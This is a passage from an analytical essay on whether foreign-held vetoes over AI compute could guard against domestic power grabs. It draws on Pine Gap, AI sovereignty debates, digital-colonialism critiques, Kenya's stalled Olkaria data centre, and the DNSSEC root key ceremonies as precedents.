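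Defenders of the Pine Gap arrangement can point to the real access Australians have there. The Nautilus Institute's *Australia's participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* found Australian participation "effectively complete", except that one American cryptographic room was off limits. The scholar Desmond Ball told parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties that since 1980 Australians had chaired the committee that meets each morning to decide what the antennas will monitor for the next 24 hours (*An Agreement to extend the period of operation*, 1999).

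Critics say the partnership is much less equal than ministers suggest. The journalist Peter Cronau, in Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026), notes that the chief of the base is always an American and that the United States controls the satellites, the software and the communications networks. Using estimates from about a decade ago, he counts roughly 50 Australian officials among some 180 people doing the intelligence work. Ministers often say that half the staff are Australian, but many of the others guard, clean, cook or garden. Cronau also recounts that during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the United States put Pine Gap on nuclear alert without telling the prime minister, Gough Whitlam. This is his most alarming example, but it happened before Australians chaired the morning committee and before Australia gained the post of deputy chief in 1988.

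Australia can refuse a new capability at the base before it arrives, and it can end the whole agreement, though not quickly. Until 1988 either country could leave at a year's notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Australia, U.S. Extend Military Base Agreement Another 10 Years*. That year Australia got a larger role in running the base and accepted a ten-year commitment. Under a further extension, signed in 1998, either side could give notice only after seven years, and the agreement would end three years after that. A government that disliked the arrangement in 1998 would have had to wait until 2008, longer than three full Australian parliaments.

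It is unclear whether Australia can stop a single task. Neither official definition includes that power. The morning committee may have it in practice, but a classified agreement sets out the committee's rules and the deputy chief's authority. When the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties reviewed the 1998 extension, the defence department refused to let its members visit the base, although an American congressional committee had visited twice in 1997. The members complained that the department told them less than they could have found in a public library. They still backed the extension in principle, on what they called limited evidence. Senior ministers and opposition leaders did get full briefings, so some elected Australians knew what the country had agreed to. Little has changed for other Australians. The New Daily's *The spy base we’re not supposed to know about is getting bigger* (2026)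 reported that in October 2026 the government was refusing to say how it used the base's intelligence, while experts suggested that this intelligence was probably supporting American strikes on Iran.

The lesson about drift is probably the most useful one for a compute veto. Consent to a purpose can last for decades while the uses change, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone ever objected. A host that let a foreign judge stop its chips "to prevent a power grab" would want to see every refusal and the reasons for it. Otherwise, she might come to use the veto in a trade dispute.

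Pine Gap also avoids one of the veto's problems, because Australia would gain little by seizing the base. Australia owns the land, so in principle its soldiers could take the base whenever the government liked, but they would get only the antennas, not the satellites. A president who seizes a data centre gets the chips, so he has far more reason to try.

### Would a foreign shut-off pass an official test?

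In the same statement, Marles told parliament that defence capability adds nothing to a country's sovereignty unless its use is at that country's "absolute discretion". A capability subject to a foreign veto would fail this test. Foreign equipment can still pass it, as Marles argued in the case of the nuclear-powered submarines Australia plans to acquire with American and British help. He said that acquiring them strengthens Australia's sovereignty because Australia alone will decide how to use them. By the same logic, imported AI chips are acceptable unless a foreign party can switch them off.

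Marles was talking about weapons, and a government might be more relaxed about a data centre that processes tax returns. It is unlikely to be relaxed about the compute that runs the police and the army, which matters most here. His test also seems inconsistent with his view of Pine Gap. Australia doesn't have absolute discretion over the satellites, yet he counts the base as a direct contribution to national security. Governments evidently accept less than full control when they get enough in return, even if they define sovereignty as full control.

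*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, where everything needed for AI comes from domestic sources, from a weak form that lets trusted allies control part of it. A foreign veto is incompatible with the strong form but could be compatible with the weak one if the host trusted whoever held the veto. Frazier thinks many countries were content with weak sovereignty until recently but are now moving away from it. Late in its term, the Biden administration announced caps on the chips that most countries could buy. Canada has grown wary of buying F-35 fighter jets that depend on American maintenance. France used the AI summit it hosted in February 2025 to promote its national champion, Mistral.

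### The case against strong sovereignty

Frazier argues that if every country treats AI as a matter of national security, governments will steer money and talent towards weapons and intelligence and away from medicine or climate research. He also predicts that they will cooperate less and end up facing the hostile rivals they were arming against. He supports these predictions more with examples than with measurements. He expects strong sovereignty to concentrate AI in a few state-backed organisations with security clearances and close ties to the military. That concentration would make it easier for a would-be autocrat to seize power, so a policy that protects a country from foreign pressure may leave its citizens more exposed to their own leaders.

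Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model to estimate that each year of delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. A typical project takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. In 2025 the United States had around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone and that allies should pool their strengths. Their main concern is competition with authoritarian states, and allies can share infrastructure without giving anyone a veto. Still, judging by their figures, most countries will probably depend on foreign suppliers for compute whether or not they sign anything. For those countries, a negotiated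 veto with written limits might be better than relying on a supplier who can cut them off without any such limits.

That argument is weakest for the United States, which already has most of the machines, comes closest to being able to choose strong sovereignty, and would be giving up control it now has. The United States is also the country that MacAskill's kill switches are meant to restrain.

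## Why do critics in the Global South call foreign control of compute colonial?

None of the nine founding members in MacAskill's plan is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Countries there could join later, after the founders had written the rules and distributed the keys. Critics in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of those regions, compare this arrangement to colonial rule. A signed treaty might make a foreign veto lawful, but it would do little to reassure them, because colonised peoples also signed many treaties.

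### What the term means

Michael Kwet's influential *Digital colonialism* (2019) takes South Africa as its example. Kwet argues that American companies dominate the software, hardware and network connections that make up what he calls the architecture of the digital world. People elsewhere therefore pay these companies rent and hand over data, which he calls economic domination. The control also has political uses. Kwet argues that intelligence agencies in rich countries work with their own companies to spy on people in the Global South, and that American elites have persuaded much of the world to accept their idea of what technology is for.

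In a later essay for the Transnational Institute, Kwet warned that digital colonialism could become as serious a threat as classic colonialism was. This looks like a large overstatement, because classic colonialism involved conquest, forced labour and mass killing, but his account of how the control works doesn't depend on the comparison.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, prefer the term "data colonialism". In their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*, they argue that companies now take data from people's lives, in rich and poor countries alike, much as empires took land and labour. Their argument is less relevant to a lock on chips, which doesn't take anyone's data. Kwet's version fits better because it concerns who controls the machines.

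Applied to compute, the claim is that foreign ownership brings the owner both profit and political control. The owner collects the rent, and the owner or its government decides whether and on what terms the host may use the machines. One can exist without the other. The retired judge in the opening scene, for example, can stop the president's data centre but makes no money from it. The complaint about profit therefore doesn't apply to a protective veto, but the complaint about political control applies in full, since that control is the veto's purpose.

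The phrase "digital colonialism" has since spread well beyond *Race & Class*, the journal that published Kwet's paper. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that countries that passively accept dependence on foreign AI risk digital colonialism, in which dominant powers supply essential systems on terms that "vassal states" can't control. It describes governments across Latin America, Africa and most of Asia providing land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips and the models.

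### Who has the machines?

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examined how much AI compute each country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They checked the public listings of nine large cloud companies and recorded which "cloud regions", or clusters of connected data centres, offered AI chips.

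ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a census of 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread over 33 countries, had AI chips. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them. Brazil was the only country in South America with any AI chips, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Ownership was even more concentrated, with American companies running 87 of these regions, about two-thirds, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. If sovereignty requires a data centre at home run by a domestic company, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it. Even they mostly use Nvidia chips, the vast majority of which are made in Taiwan.

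The census shows where AI chips are available, but not how many there are. It counts 26 regions with AI chips in the United States and 27 in the European Union, so the two look equal even though the United States has far more computing power. It also leaves out government supercomputers, companies' private clusters and small local cloud firms, so a country missing from the list may still have some AI compute. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has since automated the method and now checks smaller units than regions. But the OECD's *AI compute* explains that a location is placed in the top tier if it offers just one top-tier chip model, and that cloud companies still don't disclose how many chips they have.

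The gap looks wider when measured by capacity. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts Africa and Latin America together at 3 percent of global AI compute. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) gives Africa 0.6 percent of all data centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

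Scarcity also raises the price of compute. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of $7.32, according to a price tracker quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

A data centre on local soil isn't necessarily under the host's control. Besides the large American share described earlier, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that, leaving Chinese firms aside, companies from the host country operated just 11 percent of the projects, weighted by investment. The true share could be much higher, because projects worth 36 percent of the total had no identifiable operator. The data also stop in late 2024.

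Governments have since announced many projects of their own. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But the Middle East and East Asia account for over 80 percent of what it tracks, so Africa and Latin America have seen little of this growth. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that "sovereign" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others increase local control but often shift a country's dependence rather than reduce it.

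### What southern governments and scholars want

Official language is usually milder than Kwet's. Richardson and colleagues note that India's data centre policy stresses hosting data centres at home to protect national interests. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that AI was turning into an oligopoly of knowledge. Both are complaints about being excluded or dependent, and having more machines at home would partly address them, though machines subject to a foreign veto would be a less fitting response.

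India has also shown that a large southern country can turn down foreign technology. Facebook had to abandon its "Free Basics" service there, which gave people free access to a limited set of websites. Kwet (2019) cites this episode in *Viewpoint*. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a study of the South's influence on AI safety, suggests that companies might one day have to train advanced models in countries such as India to access local data. Those countries could then set their own conditions.

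Others compare compute to oil. "Oil-producing countries have had an oversized influence on international affairs," Lehdonvirta said in remarks quoted by ITPro, and he expects something similar for countries that produce compute. For most of the South, however, the comparison is discouraging. Governments from Mexico to Iraq could nationalise oil because it lay under their own soil. In AI, the scarce part is the chip, which comes from abroad. The host supplies land and power, which a company can often find elsewhere.

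Chip suppliers have already used that advantage for political ends. An Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times report cited in TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. *Global Divide* also describes African officials negotiating with Huawei to adapt existing data centres for Chinese-made chips, which would make them reliant on a different foreign supplier.

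### The data centre at Olkaria

In May 2024, during a state visit to Washington by Kenya's president, William Ruto, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced a $1 billion investment package for Kenya. The main item was a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, which would run on geothermal energy. In G42's announcement, Ruto called the partnership "bigger than technology itself".

G42 and its partners were to build the data centre, which would run Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Interface's *Microsoft pivots in East Africa* (2024) noted that Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 a month earlier. Microsoft has since called G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company" on its blog. The Kenyan government would support the project with a "cloud-first" policy, encouraging ministries and state companies to move their computing to the cloud. The site would also belong to a "trusted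 data zone", where other countries' data could be "governed by their local laws, even while stored and resident in Kenya". The letter of intent was between the two companies and Kenya's technology ministry, but the American and Emirati governments helped to draft it.

The announcement doesn't specify who could switch the data centre off, but several parties probably could have. Microsoft could have suspended its customers' accounts, and Washington could have ordered it to do so. G42 would have had staff and equipment in the building, and its government would have had influence over the company. Kenya could have cut the electricity, but that would have cut off its own ministries along with every other user. These are examples of accidental supplier power. They would have covered a good part of the Kenyan state, though none would have existed to protect Kenyans from their president.

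The project then ran into trouble over money and electricity. According to officials cited in Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), Kenya's Treasury never approved the funding the technology ministry wanted, and by May 2026 the developers hadn't broken ground. Ruto blamed the power supply, saying that "to switch on that one data center," the country would have to cut power to half its people. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) instead reported that Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a set amount of capacity every year, and that talks broke down when it couldn't promise as much as Microsoft wanted.

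Ruto's explanation is the weaker of the two. Sandy Okoth, an official at the investment agency Invest Kenya, said in the allAfrica article that Kenya can generate about 3,000 megawatts and that demand peaks at about 2,400. The data centre would have started at 100 megawatts, or about 4 percent of peak demand. The later expansion to 1,000 megawatts would have needed 42 percent, still less than half. Okoth thought the main obstacle was risk, because the guarantees would have made Kenyan taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" for a private investment.

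Kenya's government maintains that Microsoft's Olkaria data center project has "not failed or withdrawn", as a senior official put it in Windows Central's *Kenya president warns Microsoft's $1 billion AI data center will switch off*. TechRadar's *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center project hits a major hurdle* reports that a smaller 60-megawatt project with a local developer, EcoCloud, was also under discussion. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) still called Olkaria Microsoft's most stalled African project in its headline.

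Critics can find a good deal of support in this story. Two foreign governments helped write the terms, the companies wanted Kenyans to carry much of the risk, and Kenya's public services would have run on foreign-operated machines. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) compares the plan with nearby foreign-owned greenhouses in Naivasha, which grow flowers for export, and describes technology companies seeking cheap resources and lax regulation.

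But Kenya refused the guarantees and the companies had to accept that, which isn't how colonies worked. Kenya also had more than one possible supplier, since it is one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators. "Colonial" seems too strong a word for this deal. The weaker charge of unequal bargaining is fair, because Kenya was free to refuse but had no large data centre at Olkaria by late 2026.

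### The particular objection to a protective veto

A supporter of a foreign veto could argue that Olkaria was a commercial deal, while a protective veto would exist to benefit Kenyans. But empires also claimed to rule for the benefit of their subjects, and critics have a more specific historical reason to doubt the argument.

In 1954, the CIA armed and paid a force of exiles to overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whom the American government described as a communist threat. If his ministries had run on licensed chips with a keyholder in Washington, that keyholder could have let the licences lapse in the week of the invasion and claimed to be defending democracy. A veto designed to stop power grabs would have helped one succeed. The United States and Britain had organised a coup in Iran the year before. Both would be near the top of most lists of keyholders for a new scheme,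 because the likeliest candidates are rich democracies with advanced technology.

The veto also makes a foreigner the judge of who legitimately governs. That judgment was easy in the opening scene, because the president had plainly lost. In a real dispute, both candidates may claim to have won, the courts may be partisan, and the keyholder may know the country mainly from newspapers in her own language. She would still have to take a side, because letting the chips run would favour whoever is in office and stopping them would favour his opponent.

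The hardest complaint to answer is that those who hold the veto wouldn't accept one themselves. Australia's defence minister wants "absolute discretion" over the use of defence capabilities. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to keep non-European providers from running cloud services for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. Forethought suspects that the United States wouldn't accept kill switches held by its closest allies. If governments that rich and secure won't accept a veto held by their friends, they can hardly call a former colony paranoid for refusing one.

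Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of the countries engaged in compute governance were in the Global North. A veto designed by those countries would probably suit them, even if they all meant well.

### The haves and the have-nots

Critics have made a similar complaint for more than half a century about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All five still have nuclear weapons. India never joined, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

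A foreign veto could divide countries in much the same way, between those that hold keys and those whose machines need them. It would be more intrusive than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because key holders could remotely shut down another country's machines, while nuclear inspectors can visit a member's reactors and report what they find but can't turn them off.

A foreign veto over compute would also offer host governments less than nuclear disarmament agreements do. A state that gives up nuclear weapons gets some assurance that its neighbours have given them up too, which even a fairly cynical government can see as a benefit. A compute veto would protect citizens from their own government, which cynical governments don't usually want.

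But the comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also suggests that countries might accept a veto. Almost every country has joined the treaty despite its inequality, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Some did so under pressure from the great powers, but many evidently decided that an unfair treaty was better than none. Unequal rules can last if the weaker side gets something it wants. For a compute veto, that might have to be the compute itself, at a price and on terms that Kenya couldn't get from Microsoft and G42.

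### Would citizens gain from it anyway?

Supporters of a foreign veto can answer that this criticism considers states but leaves out the people who live in them. Most coups since 1950 have been in Africa and Latin America, and courts and parliaments in young democracies are generally less able to stop a leader who wants to stay in power. If an outside check is worth having anywhere, it is probably in these countries. A Kenyan who fears her own police more than the British government may reasonably want Britain to hold the veto.

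This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a government's objections are its people's objections, but it doesn't show that London would use the key well. A lock would also add little in East Africa, where all the data centres together had a live load of 30 megawatts, according to a 2025 industry report cited in the allAfrica article. A president there who wanted to replace his civil servants with AI systems would have to rent most of the compute from abroad, and the provider could already cut him off. A lock would matter more in countries with many machines of their own, such as India, but those countries also have more power to refuse it.

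Another reply is that rulers have long used talk of sovereignty to protect themselves. The Organisation of African Unity made non-interference a founding principle, and in 1975 its members chose Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, as chairman. Hawkins and colleagues point out that autocrats have also invoked the supremacy of the state in debates about governing the internet.

That is not a reason to dismiss the objection, because a dictator who says that foreign powers have backed coups is right about the coups. The reply does undermine any president who uses Kwet's argument to demand sole control of the machines. A data centre under one man's command is about as far as one in Seattle from what Kwet proposes, which is decentralised technology that puts control "directly into the hands of the people".

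### Could southern countries hold the keys?

The most promising reply to this criticism is to give the keys to people outside the United States and Europe, which the cryptography allows. A threshold scheme for a Kenyan data centre could divide the key among, say, judges in Ghana, Botswana, Brazil and India, or give it to a regional body such as the African Union. The Union's founding treaty bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities, so African states have already agreed, on paper, that other African states may judge how a government took office.

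Brazil and Argentina, which both had secretive nuclear programmes, have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s, and both are subject to the same checks. Southern states could hold parts of one another's compute keys on similar terms, although shutting down a neighbour's ministries would be much harder than inspecting its sites and filing a report.

Keys held in the Global South would answer most of the complaint about former colonial powers. They would help less with judging legitimacy, because a regional body is made up largely of presidents, some of whom took or kept power by dubious means and may go easy on a colleague. A key in Accra would add a check on the president in Nairobi, but it would leave the original dependence, and Washington's existing check, in place. The chips would still come from American designers and a Taiwanese factory, and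 Washington could still stop sales or give orders to American cloud companies.

Pooling the machines as well as the keys would go further. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries outside the United States and China don't need to make everything themselves, but need enough shared compute to make their "dependence reversible". A regional pool could give its members somewhere else to run essential services if a supplier or keyholder abused its position. But someone would have to pay for it and find the electricity, and Olkaria shows how hard that can be.

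Rich states would still be exempt, and they can fully answer that complaint only by accepting a veto too. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a power grab there could draw on far more machines than one in Kenya. MacAskill's plan would already let foreign leaders in allied capitals stop half of a shared project. If Kenya, Brazil and India also held switches over American data centres, critics of digital colonialism would have much less to object to, and the keyholders would have more varied interests than nine close allies do. But the United States would have to consent, and it is unlikely to want India to hold a switch when it might not tolerate one held by Canada.

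## What do the internet's root key ceremonies show?

Volunteers from Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka already hold keys to a critical system in the United States. Several times a year, some of them travel there to help sign the records at the top of the internet's address system. Their keys give them much less power than the judge in the opening scene has, so the arrangement is a weaker precedent for a foreign-held veto than it appears.

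The domain name system (DNS) turns the names people type, such as a bank's web address, into the numbers computers use to find one another. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .nl, and those servers point to the ones below them. The original design had no strong way to check that an answer was genuine, so an attacker could send a bank's customers to a fake site. A set of extensions called DNSSEC lets each level sign its records and confirm the keys of the level below.

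Every check ends at a single root key, because nothing above the root can authenticate it. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after the key through its affiliate PTI. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* calls the key "a kind of master key". ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that the root key signs only a second key, which the American company Verisign uses to sign the root zone itself.

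### Inside a ceremony

PTI normally uses the root key four times a year, alternating between guarded buildings in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key sits inside a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires smart cards from three of them to switch the device on. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

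1. Two staff members, an administrator and an internal witness, open the safe room together.
2. Two more staff members open the safes. One safe holds the device and the other holds a set of deposit boxes.
3. Each officer unlocks a box with a metal key brought from home and takes out a sealed bag containing a smart card.
4. Staff insert the cards, check that Verisign's file is authentic, and sign the keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter.
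5. The officers' cards go back into sealed bags and stay in the building.

A ceremony takes at least seven people in four roles and usually lasts three or four hours. IANA, the record-keeping service that PTI runs, lists the current volunteers in *Trusted Community Representatives*. The 14 crypto officers come from 13 countries, and only one is American. They are unpaid, apart from help with travel, and IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone who works for PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

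Seven other volunteers hold recovery shares, which are fragments of the key that decrypts a backup of the root key. Any five of them together can restore the backup. Two of the seven are American, and the others come from China, New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, and Trinidad and Tobago. They keep the cards holding their shares themselves, perhaps in a local bank, and travel only in an emergency, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

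External auditors also attend the ceremonies, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) notes, and an accounting firm audits the operation every year. Anyone can watch the live stream, which usually gets between a few hundred and a few thousand views, according to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry. After the ceremony in El Segundo on August 12, 2026, PTI published footage from three cameras, an annotated script and the device's logs on the page for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

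### Witnesses without a veto

Although a ceremony needs three of the seven officers, five of them could not stop the root from being signed by staying at home. Their metal keys only open boxes in a building that PTI's staff control. Under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the officers are unavailable and the existing signatures are about to expire, staff film themselves drilling the boxes, take out the cards and sign. If they can't get into either of the two ceremony buildings, they can make a temporary key somewhere else and publish that.

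The procedure covers "unforeseen events" and doesn't mention a refusal, but officers who stayed away in protest would be as unavailable as officers who were ill. Staff had drilled safe deposit boxes before, when two volunteers resigned, according to workshop slides from IANA (2020).

The recovery holders are in a stronger position because staff can't reach their cards, and nobody can open the backup without those cards. But they can't stop the root from working. PTI needs the backup only if its devices fail, and if the recovery holders don't come, staff can make a new key.

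The volunteers are therefore witnesses who can report misuse but can't prevent it, as someone with a veto could. A serving officer explains in *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, that the volunteers observe and unlock boxes while ICANN's staff do the signing. If staff secretly opened a box between ceremonies to make false signatures, the volunteers would probably notice a broken seal or a wrong serial number on their next visit, but the signatures would already exist by then.

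PTI calculates that, if 5 percent of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. Like the simplest threshold calculations, this assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', but an order from their employer would reach all the staff at once. Drilling the boxes open would make the officers' cooperation unnecessary.

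This design is reasonable, because both PTI and internet users everywhere would consider a root that nobody can sign a disaster. People would also demand an emergency override for a lock on AI compute once hospitals and tax offices depended on the chips. But a host government would probably want its own officials to control the override, and they are the people the lock is supposed to restrain.

### The ceremony during the pandemic

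PTI had to use its emergency plans twice in early 2020. In February, the day before a ceremony, a safe wouldn't open, and drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. PTI's president, Kim Davies, describes this in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* as one of the worst cases the team had previously only contemplated. Then the pandemic closed borders, and most of the officers couldn't travel.

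In late March, Davies told a mailing list of DNS engineers that PTI had considered three options: a normal ceremony, one with only US-based volunteers, or one with only staff. PTI was now focusing on the staff-only ceremony, and he said its buildings had been designed with that possibility in mind. Staff would either ask three volunteers to send their box keys or drill the boxes open. Sergey Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the cards without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, answered that he hoped confidence didn't depend on the volunteers alone, because anyone could watch and outside auditors checked the process.

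The Register (2020) reported that four officers agreed to send their keys, wrapped in opaque material and sealed in tamper-evident bags. Four people in the Los Angeles area stood in for them. ICANN's executives and board still had to approve the plan, according to *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (Davies, 2020). On April 23, a small group of staff held the ceremony in El Segundo while the volunteers watched online. The staff signed keys for three quarters instead of one so that nobody would need to meet again until about February 2021, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020).

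PTI handled this openly and with the volunteers' help, but it could have gone ahead without them by drilling open their safe deposit boxes. Because of the extra signatures, an officer who changed his mind in May would have had nothing to refuse until the following year. Even in normal times, staff produce each quarter's signatures at least 33 days before the quarter begins. A compute keyholder who signed operating licences that far ahead would lose the power to refuse for just as long.

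The pandemic also shows why a real veto would be risky. IANA's slides describe the dispersal of roles around the world as "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from this kind of threat. Suppose the officers had kept their cards at home and staff had no way to proceed without them. If neither the officers nor the cards could travel, the last signatures would have run out in July 2020, and computers that check signatures would have started rejecting answers from the root, even though nobody had decided to stop the signing.

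### What the US government gave up in 2016

In the terms used for AI compute, the United States is the host state, and most of the officers are foreign keyholders. The United States was also the supervisor until October 1, 2016, when the Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire. Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues wrote the first rules for the key, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2010), to meet the department's requirements. Verisign used to maintain the root zone under an agreement with the government and now does so under a contract with ICANN.

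The buildings and organisations stayed where they were. PTI has its office in Los Angeles, and California law governs its rules for the key. Those rules allow PTI to disclose confidential information, including private keys, in response to legal process such as a subpoena. A court might not get a usable key, since the key leaves its device only in encrypted form. But PTI's rules wouldn't give it grounds to refuse, and government orders could go further than a subpoena.

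The officer writing for APNIC worries about this concentration in one country. If the US government restricted access to the sites, volunteers from other countries couldn't do their jobs, so the officer asks whether ICANN should open a site near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. Davies had raised the same possibility in 2020, but warned that extra sites would be expensive, give attackers more targets, and each sit unused for longer. Both sites are still in the United States. The 2016 change ended the US government's formal supervision, but federal agents could still enter either building, and a crypto officer in Harare couldn't stop them.

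### What does protect the root

The root key is useful only because other people set their machines to trust it. Internet providers, companies and universities run servers called resolvers, which look up domain names for their users. A resolver that checks signatures keeps its own copy of the public half of the root key, known as a trust anchor, and its operator decides which keys to keep. If the US government took the root key and signed false records, operators abroad could delete that key from their resolvers and install another. Twelve organisations run the servers that publish the root zone, and some might refuse to distribute a false one.

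Publicity matters because operators need to know when something has gone wrong. A volunteer who finds a drilled box can't undo the key's misuse, but she can tell thousands of engineers who can make the key useless.

This protection has limits. When PTI replaced the root key in October 2026, ICANN reported within days that the change had gone as planned, although some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. That shows operators around the world can move to a new key, but most resolvers do so automatically, once the new key has appeared for 30 days under the old key's signature, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains. A revolt would be much harder, because operators would have to act against ICANN's instructions and agree on a replacement. PTI's emergency plan gives them at least 30 days to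 install a new key. They could stop checking signatures much sooner, but would lose DNSSEC's protection.

Secret misuse would be harder still to resist. An intelligence agency that had the necessary keys and could intercept one person's traffic might send false records to that person alone. Everyone else would see a normal root and have no reason to stop trusting it. The ceremonies make it difficult to use the key secretly, but if someone did, operators wouldn't know to respond.

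### Does AI compute have an equivalent?

A misused root key becomes useless when enough operators ignore it, but a data centre works for whoever controls the building, the power supply and the chips. If the president in the opening scene uses his machines to track the opposition, engineers in Germany can condemn him, but that won't slow the machines down.

A resolver's operator can choose which root key it trusts, and this freedom protects the public from a bad keyholder. Giving the owner of a locked AI chip the same freedom would defeat the lock, because the host government would install its own key and issue itself licences. The host therefore can't switch to a better keyholder if the foreign one abuses its position.

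The same difference could make a compute veto stronger than any power the crypto officers have. If the volunteers are absent, PTI's staff can make a new root key, because resolvers can accept a new one. Chips that permanently trusted only a foreign key would reject a key made by the host. The judge would then have a real veto if she kept her key abroad and the president's engineers could not defeat the chips' protections.

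The nearest equivalent to the operators' refusal to trust a bad key is a supplier's power to withhold spare parts and new chips. That takes effect over months or years, so a president who needs his data centre for three weeks can mostly ignore it.

The ceremonies are a better model for keeping a keyholder honest. Since 2010, volunteers from rich and poor countries have taken part in a routine technical procedure in front of cameras and auditors. A compute scheme could similarly publish each approval and refusal, leaving out sensitive details of the jobs. Citizens of the host state would then know far more about how the veto is used than Australians know about Pine Gap. The published record would also be a fairly easy way to show that judges in Ghana or Brazil could hold keys competently, although the ceremonies' crypto officers have never had to decide whether a government is legitimate.

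### Ukraine's request to ICANN

ICANN did have to respond to a political request in 2022. On February 28, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily. He also asked it to help revoke the certificates that secure Russian websites and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued this would limit Russian propaganda and help people find reliable information elsewhere.

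ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. In a letter quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that "ICANN has been built to ensure that the Internet works" and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. For national domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised people in the country concerned. Marby said global policies didn't allow ICANN to disconnect those domains on its own initiative, according to InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022).

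Domain Incite suggested that Ukraine had overestimated ICANN's powers, and Marby wrote that no single actor could shut the internet down, as The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand* reported. These arguments are only partly convincing, because PTI and Verisign process every change to the root zone and so had the technical means to delete Russia's entries, even if Russian networks could have kept using an old copy. ICANN lacked permission to make the change and chose not to act without it. The crypto officers, one of whom was Russian, had no say because their cards don't control what the root zone contains.

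ICANN was probably right to stay neutral. Removing the domains would have harmed ordinary Russians, including opponents of the war, and made every government wonder whether its own domain was next. Many would have had good reason to build a separate root. But a compute keyholder who reasoned the same way would never stop the president's chips, because stopping them always harms some ordinary users and means taking a side. A treaty could give her the explicit authority that Marby said he lacked. Its parties would also have to choose someone prepared to use that authority, whereas ICANN looks for people who will keep the system running.

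## What happened to the US nuclear weapons at Incirlik in 2016?

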